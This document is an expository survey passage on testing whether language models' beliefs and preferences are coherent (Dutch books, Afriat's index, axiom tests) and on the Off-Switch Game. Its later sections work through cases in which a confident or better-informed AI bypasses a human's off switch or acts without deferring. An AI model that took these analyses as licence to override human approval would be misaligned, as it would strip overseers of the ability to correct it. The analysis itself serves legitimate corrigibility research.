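Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. If it acts on these probabilities, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. These bets form a Dutch book because the two tickets together cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1 whether or not it rains, so the model is certain to lose 10 cents. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest sure loss per dollar of face value, which here is 5 cents because the tickets have a total face value of $2. A computer can find this number quickly even when the model gives probabilities for many overlapping events.

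The economist Sydney Afriat proved a similar theorem for preferences in 1967. An agent that buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket was cheaper and the agent always wants more, it strictly prefers the first. Some utility function fits all of the agent's purchases if and only if these revealed preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

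Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and loaves. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the agent has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other. Afriat's cost-efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. The tester shrinks the budgets used to work out what the agent could have afforded until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens once the budgets fall below $8, so the index is 8/10, or 0.8. An agent with no contradictions scores 1.

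An agent could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs and preferences consistently. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the condition under which one set of credences and one utility function can explain a set of bets, provided that the agent is not risk-seeking. Suppose such an agent has $15, rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets cost $1, and it buys 6 rain tickets and 3 dry ones. Buying more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. Later it has $3, both kinds cost $1, and it buys 1 rain ticket and 2 dry ones, which makes sense only if it thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain. No single set of credences fits both purchases, but Afriat's test doesn't detect this, because the agent couldn't have afforded the first bundle on the second occasion and so revealed no contradictory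 preference.

When Andrews wrote in August 2026, nobody seemed to have run a test of this last kind on a language model. This gap matters because theorems about AI agents usually assume coherent beliefs and coherent preferences together.

Passing any of these tests shows only that the collected answers are consistent with the axiom tested. For instance, no finite set of answers can violate continuity, because there is always a smaller probability the tester didn't try. The tester must also decide which questions count as the same, or relabelling would again let any pattern of answers pass. Andrews treats different wordings of a problem as the same problem, so a model that answers them differently fails.

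### What the direct tests found

Language models have done well on Afriat's test. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a larger test might reveal more contradictions.

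The probabilities that language models state seem to fit the axioms less well. Andrews cites work from 2024 that found systematic incoherence in several families of models, and work from 2025 that found substantial contradictions between forecasts of logically related events. The contradictions remained even when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Tak and colleagues tested each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms on models with and without extended reasoning. For completeness, they asked models to choose between options such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, asking each question twice with the options in opposite orders. A model could answer "indifferent", but it failed if it called the options incomparable or if its choice changed with the order. For transitivity, they checked whether preferences among three options formed a cycle. For continuity, they offered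 a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in five-point steps, and looked for a single switch from one option to the other. For independence, they checked whether a preference between two lotteries stayed the same when both were mixed with a third.

Reasoning improved compliance with the axioms across model families and sizes. Without it, models often failed to meet requirements that Tak and colleagues consider basic. Prompts and internal adjustments that made a model act angry, sad, joyful or afraid slightly reduced compliance.

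These scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because the prompt in the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise its monetary gain. Someone who makes the usual choices in Allais's example, and so violates independence, could pass these tests by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic. The results show that reasoning models are good at pursuing a goal they are given, but provide less evidence about their preferences when they aren't given one.

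Tak and colleagues also tried gambles without such an instruction. Qwen3-4B, the small reasoning model they studied most closely, still chose almost exactly by expected payoff. But it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. This is ambiguity aversion, and if it persists whichever side of the unknown bet wins, no single set of credences can explain it. So a model can look like an expected utility maximiser when it is given the probabilities but not when it has to estimate them itself.

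We can't always tell how a model interprets the question. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-4B wrote that an AI can't receive money and that the user might expect "indifferent", then went back and forth several times before choosing the $30. An answer like this may reflect a guess about the purpose of the test more than a preference for money.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did not specify a goal for the models. They asked twelve models, all without extended reasoning, to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. Each model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the model's internal score for each letter directly. For the other five, they mostly had to estimate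 how often the model chose each letter by asking repeatedly.

Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, all twelve models chose it every time. Circular preferences were rare. The transitivity score was 1.000 for four models and at least 0.95 for all the others except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. A simple formula that values a portfolio at μ − β(μ² + σ²) described the choices fairly well. Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model is risk-averse. β was positive for every model but varied almost fourfold. For example, if one portfolio has a 10% return and 30% standard deviation and another has 6% and 10%, the formula predicts that Qwen 3 (8B) will choose the first and Ministral 3 (8B) the second.

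The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster changed details that shouldn't matter. When offered two identical portfolios labelled A and B, most models almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing for transitivity. Averaging is a sensible way to look for an underlying preference, but a model managing somebody's money gets the options in one order and chooses once.

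Thornley's First Theorem assumes that an agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. When models chose between two portfolios, adding a third that was worse than both changed the odds between the first two. On a scale where 1 means no change, Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 0.920 and Gemma 4 scored 0.122. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds had changed by a factor of about 15. These results don't quite contradict the assumption, because the third portfolio usually changed how strongly a model favoured one of the other two, not which one it favoured. But it could reverse a model's choice when the model was close to indifferent.

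Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness" score, but it measures only whether a model answered with one of the letters offered, so it can't show whether the model has preferential gaps.

### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of preferences. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility function in which each event's utility varies randomly around an average. If one event's average is 1 higher than another's, and the difference between their utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the function predicts that the model will choose the event with the higher average 84% of the time.

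The function fitted better for more capable models. In the largest models, preferences among three events were circular less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, which supports the prediction that more capable models are more coherent.

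Their case is weakest on completeness. They treated a model's preferences as more complete when it chose more decisively. But the prompt told the model to answer only "A" or "B", so a model with no preference could not indicate this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they preferred both equally or that it depends. When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these two additional answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

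Forcing a model to choose can also create preferences that look alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale, whose midpoint meant valuing lives equally, with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. A model's scores were more uniform across countries on the five-point scale, while the four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, much as in the original study.

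A model that values lives equally or answers "it depends" may still have complete preferences. Valuing lives equally is indifference, which completeness allows, and "it depends" may just be a request for more detail. To tell indifference from a missing preference, a tester would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options in this way, but to look for contradictions rather than gaps. For each of 100 events that Mazeika and colleagues had used, they wrote seven versions, from least to most desirable, by changing one relevant feature. They then asked models to choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

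The test covered 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences had no reversal. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best at 80.1%, and a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, with no assistant training, did worst at 10.1%. Yet when models compared two versions of the same event directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. In the clearest cases, a model would therefore prefer A-plus to A and A to B, but B to A-plus.

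This is a strict test, because a single small dip in the sequence counts as a failure. Chance could cause some dips, but Ajayi and colleagues used settings that minimise randomness, and most of the models' choices were close to unanimous. The language models did well on less strict measures. Most sequences rose overall, and a simple statistical model that used the version's place in the sequence accurately predicted choices left out of the fitting.

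The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because a utility function can predict most of a model's answers while many contradictions remain. That approximation may be good enough for forecasting. But a theorem that assumes exact transitivity doesn't cover a model with these contradictions unless someone extends the proof to agents that nearly satisfy the axiom. A good score on this test also doesn't establish completeness, since a model that chose every version exactly half the time would pass with no reversals.

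Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Developers often train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Reasoning raised all three scores, but it lowered the score of another version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

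The contradictions were also more common on some subjects. Averaged over the models without reasoning, about 40% of sequences about religion or personal freedom had no reversal, compared with 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores a related possibility, that one model's repeated answers mix several rankings. If so, the model may contradict itself the way a company board does when its members vote. A single fitted utility function would then describe a blend of rankings that might not determine any particular answer.

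### From stated preferences to behaviour

Most of these results come from asking a model what it would prefer, whereas theorems about shutdown and power-seeking concern what an agent does. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum, but the model was still only answering questions. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, which is much better than chance when there are many paintings.

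In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. First they repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues in four domains. Three involved saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and the fourth involved political policies. They fitted a utility function for each model in each domain and tested it on choices not used in the fitting. The 28 functions predicted 94.4% of these choices correctly on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%. The functions also almost always gave a higher utility to saving more members of the same group.

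By the usual standard, these models had very coherent preferences. Zhou and Ackerman next told each model that it was competing to produce the best essay, grant-proposal abstract, report on a technical failure or translation from Chinese, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority verdict counted.

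If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. There were 28 combinations of model and task, and not one showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome. To check that the method could detect an effect, Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt:

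| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, ignoring ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to make a great effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

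The plea for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to do better and the judges were able to detect it. After the plea, models wrote longer essays with deeper arguments. The preferred outcomes had no comparable effect on the essays.

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several other explanations. A larger difference in utility didn't reliably make the preferred outcome win more often, so the problem wasn't that the outcomes in each pair were too similar in value. Nor were the models already doing their best, since their entries for highly ranked outcomes were no better than the ordinary entries that the plea had easily beaten. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. Entries written to save 1,000 lives were no better than those written for a competition with nothing at stake.

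The result could still be consistent with expected utility maximisation. A model that doubted the sponsor would pay, or that didn't expect extra effort to affect the verdict, would have no reason to try harder. The result for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this explanation, because in that case the promised consequence did change the work. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the models may have been reacting to harmful words rather than weighing consequences. The experiment does undermine the step from a well-fitting utility function to a prediction about conduct, since an observer who took the fitted utilities and the prompt at face value would have predicted an effect that didn't occur.

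Other tests have found some connection between preferences and behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on the recipient. This is closer to the influence that Zhou and Ackerman looked for and didn't find. Preferences may therefore affect only some kinds of behaviour. If so, a tester would have to check the particular behaviour that a theorem is about.

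*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games to make a more direct comparison. It fitted preferences to models' answers, then used them to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would obtain for themselves.

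The evidence on stated beliefs is mixed too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to attempt contracts, and their decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined screening for kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concluded that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict what they do in such settings. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' actions reflected information about a patient's diagnosis that was missing from the probabilities they stated. Someone testing the models on those probabilities alone would have misjudged what they were acting on.

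### What a passing score would justify

If a model passed all these tests, its answers would fit some utility function and some set of credences. To conclude that it belongs to a theorem's agent class, we would also need to know that the same utilities and credences govern its actions, including in situations the tester never asked about. The experiments on effort show that utilities and credences that fit a model's answers very well may still not govern its actions.

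A model may also satisfy the axioms only while it plays one role. Andrews reports a 2025 finding by Wen that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made it substantially worse at Afriat's test. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each test, since it isn't obvious that a model's answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role. This is reasonable for measuring consistency, but a pass then applies only to the model in that role. The same weights might belong to a theorem's agent class under one prompt and not under another, so it is unclear what should count as the agent.

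Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held when they translated the questions into seven languages, changed the capitalisation or added unrelated text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) classes these as changes in the form of the question, and argues that the context in which people deploy a model changes its preferences. A company that gives a model a job, a set of tools and a page of instructions changes much more than the form of the question.

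A model can satisfy the axioms and still have bad goals. If its preferences satisfy all four axioms, and we reverse every preference so that the model seeks what it used to avoid, the new preferences satisfy the axioms too. Andrews similarly argues that beliefs and utilities can fit together perfectly and both be terrible, and so recommends coherence tests only as a supplement to other checks. Andrews also proposes penalising incoherence during training. That could make a model more predictable, but some designers hope to keep an agent safe through gaps in its preferences, and a penalty that enforced completeness would remove those gaps.

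## What must be assumed about an agent's beliefs and learning?

An agent with coherent beliefs and preferences can still fall outside the class of agents a theorem covers because of how it expects to learn. This matters for guarantees that an AI agent will defer to people, many of which rest on the idea that an agent that wants what people want, but isn't sure what that is, has a reason to let them correct it.

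### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a theorem. A robot moves first. It can take some action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know U, so it has a probability distribution over U's possible values.

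Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Then waiting is never worse in expectation than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Acting yields U, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields whichever is larger. Waiting therefore improves on acting when U is negative and on switching off when U is positive. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two expected improvements.

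Neth develops an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Rob should ask even if it is confident that she will like the hotel. For example, if the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

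The result requires Alice's answer to depend on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, asking her would lead randomly to acting or switching off, which on average could never beat the better of the two. The result also requires Rob to be uncertain about U. If Rob already knew U, asking could not improve on its own choice, and Rob would avoid asking if it thought Alice might get the answer wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

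### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their reasoning to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good proved that, under certain conditions, learning something before choosing never makes an agent do worse in expectation if the agent gives up nothing to learn it.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. The agent thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so it shouldn't bet. But it also thinks that A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, and that rain and sunshine are equally likely. The expected payoffs are:

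| | Rain | Sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Bet on B | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick a row, and the best average is 0. An agent that sees an accurate forecast first can pick the best entry in each column, for an average of 0.25. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the general proof in these terms. The average of the column maximums is always at least as high as the maximum of the row averages, because picking the same row in every column is one of the things an informed agent can do. In symbols, if p(E) is the probability of learning E, and EU(f | E) is the expected utility of option f given E, then

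Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where each maximum is over the available options and the sum is over everything the agent might learn.

"Free" means that learning changes neither the options nor how much the agent values their outcomes. Rob's questions may not be free. If answering annoys Alice by more than 0.5, the confident Rob should book without asking. Asking might also change what Alice wants, and Neth notes that Rob could then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that Good's theorem requires the state of the world to be independent of the agent's choice, a condition that can fail in games because other players may react to that choice.

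Neth sets most of these complications aside and focuses on the guarantee's three main assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it is certain that it will conditionalize, and Alice's answer reveals what she wants.

### Agents that would rather not know

The squaring agent sometimes refuses free information, because it prefers B to the gamble on A but reverses that preference when each is mixed half and half with A. Suppose it will get A if a coin lands heads, and its choice of B or the gamble if the coin lands tails. If it chooses before the toss, it picks the gamble. If it sees the coin first, it will pick B after tails, which it considers the worse plan before the toss, so it prefers to choose without seeing the coin.

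*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) cites a proof by Peter Wakker that such cases arise not just with squaring but under any theory that permits violations of the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. The proof assumes that the agent predicts its later choices and cannot bind itself to a plan. The paper also describes Buchak's explanation, which is that evidence can mislead an agent into a worse choice than it would have made in ignorance. For an expected utility maximiser, the likely benefits of evidence always make up for this risk, but they may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

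An agent with imprecise credences, which uses a set of probabilities when its evidence doesn't single out one, can have the same problem. In an example from Bradley and Steele, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the agent knows which urn the coin picked, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet's expected value is 1. Once it knows the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected value would then refuse the bet and get 0. It would therefore pay almost 1 not to find out which urn was picked.

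Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another does better under every probability in the set. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it may permit the agent to do so. This helps to show that imprecise credences can be rational, but it is less useful for a safety guarantee, because the rule can also permit the agent not to ask Alice.

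Designers could avoid building agents that care about risk or ambiguity in these ways. Neth accepts that this is reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people care about risk and ambiguity and might want the same of an assistant that makes choices for them.

The second assumption, about conditionalization, is hard to satisfy. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and so is approximating it with guaranteed accuracy. Even an agent that always updated correctly would have to be certain that it would do so, because Good's proof uses the agent's forecast of its future beliefs. An agent that knows it is a physical system, and that physical systems malfunction, has good reason not to be certain.

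In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows how such doubt can make ignorance the better choice. Ann can bet on the second of two coin flips after seeing the first. She has no idea whether the coin is biased, so seeing one head would raise her probability of another to 2/3. An even bet of $1 on heads would then be worth 1/3 of a dollar. But she fears that with probability ε she will overreact, become 90% confident of heads, and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Given her current beliefs, that bet would be worth −$2. Looking at the first flip is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. In that case it is rational for her not to look, even if she would never actually overreact.

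One reply is that all these agents could follow a plan. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that more evidence is always worth having for an agent certain to carry out whichever plan looked best before the evidence arrived, because more evidence makes more plans available and removes none. The agent that drew marbles from urns could plan to bet on black whichever urn the coin picked, and would lose nothing by learning which urn it was. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, also compares complete policies in advance, and finds that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that judges policies by their worst expected value. A designer may be able to make a machine stick to a plan more reliably than a person would. But the agent must then be certain that it will stick to the plan, instead of certain about how it will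 update, and a malfunction could disrupt either.

The original theorem holds under weaker assumptions than this discussion suggests. When Alice is fully informed and never errs, waiting gives Rob the larger of U and 0 whatever U is, so any agent that avoids dominated options will wait. Such agents include squaring agents and can include agents with imprecise credences or preferential gaps. If Alice's refusal takes effect automatically, Rob doesn't have to update its beliefs. Failures of expected utility maximisation and conditionalization start to matter when Alice's answer leaves Rob uncertain which option is better, so the guarantee depends most heavily on the third assumption.

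### When the human's answer can mislead

Suppose Rob misunderstands Alice's answer with probability e, whether she says yes or no. If Rob defers, it will sometimes book a hotel she doesn't want or fail to book one she does. In the first example, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 30 − 0.4 × e × 20, or 18 − 26e. Booking outright is worth 10, so deferring is better until e reaches about 31%. In the second example, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once e exceeds about 1.2%.

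Let G be the expected gain from the cases where Alice wants the hotel, and L the expected loss from the cases where she doesn't. G is 18 and L is 8 in the first example, and they are 40.5 and 0.5 in the second. If the error rate is e, deferring avoids (1 − e)L through correct refusals and loses eG through mistaken ones, compared with booking outright. Deferring is therefore better only if e is below the threshold L/(G + L). For any error rate above zero, Rob will not defer if he is confident enough that Alice wants the hotel.

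Higher stakes don't change this, because multiplying every utility by a million leaves L/(G + L) the same. Russell imagines an AI system with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Neth points out that if the system were confident enough that people would accept the plan, and slightly unsure whether it would understand their answer, it would go ahead without asking.

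Rob meets all the conditions of Good's theorem, so it has no reason to avoid hearing what Alice thinks. Suppose e is 2% and Alice seems to refuse. Rob now thinks there is only a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. But she would gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 on average if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and Rob books anyway. Good's theorem doesn't show that Rob will defer, because it concerns an agent that chooses freely after learning something, and deferring means giving up the choice.

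Dropping expected utility maximisation doesn't always make matters worse. In the first example, a squaring Rob would never book without approval, since it values that at about −6.7. It defers until e reaches about 26% and switches itself off above that. In the second example, it defers until e reaches about 2.0%, whereas the ordinary Rob stops at 1.2%. A designer who cared only about avoiding unapproved bookings would prefer the squaring Rob in both cases, even though it breaks one of the assumptions that Neth isolates.

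Better microphones might reduce mishearing, but people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and give strategic answers. Benavoli and colleagues identify a source of noise that involves no mistake. People who must choose between two options they can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An AI system that assumes complete preferences will treat these choices as irrational. Designers also can't easily make Rob treat misleading answers as impossible. Neth notes that a system with such a naive model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so companies are unlikely to deploy it.

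Rob may be right to book the hotel without deferring to Alice if it has good reason to think that she would want it and that a refusal would probably be a misunderstanding. Neth agrees that this is acceptable if Rob starts with reasonable probabilities. But the Off-Switch Game was attractive because designers cannot write down a correct reward function, and an agent that always deferred would not need one. Once answers can mislead, whether Rob defers depends on its initial probabilities about what people want, which are presumably as hard to get right as a reward function.

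Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied one kind of human error. In their second theorem, the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of approving rises with U, E[π′] is its expected value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's answers reflect what she wants. The second is the loss that overruling would cause if it were unrelated to U. The robot waits when the first term is larger.

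Human error is much less damaging when people err often at low stakes and rarely at high stakes than when their error rate is fixed. If Alice errs in this way in the second hotel example, Rob keeps deferring until her error rate reaches about 8%, compared with 1.2% when every decision is equally likely to go wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats an irrational human as one who minimises her own utility, which Benavoli and colleagues call unrealistic. They assume instead that people reason well within the limits of their abilities, and prove that the robot stays under human supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the human wants. Modelling that uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot stays under supervision.

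### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

So far Alice has known everything relevant to the decision. An advanced AI system might know a great deal that its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The paper keeps the other assumptions favourable: the human and the AI want the same thing, the human is perfectly rational, and there is no penalty for asking.

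In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI has some code to do the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but the human doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

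| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for permission, the human learns nothing from its waiting. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the human keeps the same policy, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so an AI that perfectly serves a perfectly rational human will sometimes bypass her off switch.

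Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without doing worse if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. Telling the human more can make the AI defer less.

They show this with a computer that may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and code that may be of type A or type B. The six combinations are equally likely. Type A is worth 1, −2 and 3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is that the AI always waits for her approval and she approves only on version 2.0. This is worth 1 on average. If she can see the full number, the AI should run type A without asking and wait only with type B, which she should then approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0. This is worth 4/3 on average, while always waiting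 would be worth at most 7/6. Because the AI waits only with type B, she can infer the type and block the worst combination, type B on version 1.0, while the code runs in every other case.

Letting the AI talk to the human solves the problem in the file-deletion example. If the AI can tell her whether the code is legacy or modern, she can approve exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs. The AI can then always defer, and the average payoff rises to 2. In general, the AI can always defer if it can report everything it has observed. But a channel too narrow for a full report can make things worse. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single possible message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

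Garber and colleagues argue that the AI's conduct in these games may be objectionable even though, by assumption, it gives the human the highest expected payoff. The payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, and if it doesn't, a policy that maximises it by avoiding her off switch could be a bad one. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Which conditions can designers create?

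These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to predict that AI agents will defer. They are more useful to someone building an agent, because each failure points to a condition the builder should try to make hold, just as Thornley's theorems point to conditions the builder could try to violate.

Some conditions look achievable. Designers can make a refusal take effect automatically, so the agent can't ignore it. They can require the agent to report what it has observed before it asks for permission. They can also make misunderstandings rarer by having the agent repeat its question. In the second hotel example, Rob books without asking when it misreads 2% of answers. If it asks three times and follows the majority, and its errors are independent, the error rate falls to about 0.12% and it defers again. Repetition doesn't help if Alice is lying or deceiving herself, because she will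 probably give the same misleading answer each time.

Designers also have some control over how uncertain the agent is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, because overconfidence makes it hard to correct and underconfidence makes it ineffective. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness was worse when the robot had more actions to choose from, so deference may reduce usefulness more as systems take on more complicated work. They also warn that their model makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and then decide for itself.

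Other researchers try to make an agent defer by choosing what it values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game and specifies a small set of utilities sufficient for an agent to accept correction in it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) presents a game with many steps that includes the original game as a special case. The AI in this game asks because of rewards it has learned, not because it doubts what the human wants. These approaches depend less on the agent's initial probabilities, but they require builders to give the agent the intended values or rewards.

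To learn from Alice's refusals, Rob needs some view of how reliable they are. A refusal could mean that she dislikes the hotel, or that she likes it and has made a mistake. However many of her choices Rob watches, Rob can't separate what she wants from how well she pursues it without starting from some assumption about one or the other. Somebody therefore has to decide how far Rob should trust Alice before Rob has learned anything from her, which is why *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls the premise that human decisions are informative "an engineering commitment".

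## Can an agent be trained to fit the assumptions of a safety theorem?

If designers can create only some of the conditions behind the Off-Switch Game's guarantee, they might do better to start from conditions they know how to create. Thornley calls this approach constructive decision theory. It studies how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way, whereas other branches of decision theory study how people choose or how a rational agent would choose. Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions produce the behaviour people want, and a method for training agents to meet them.

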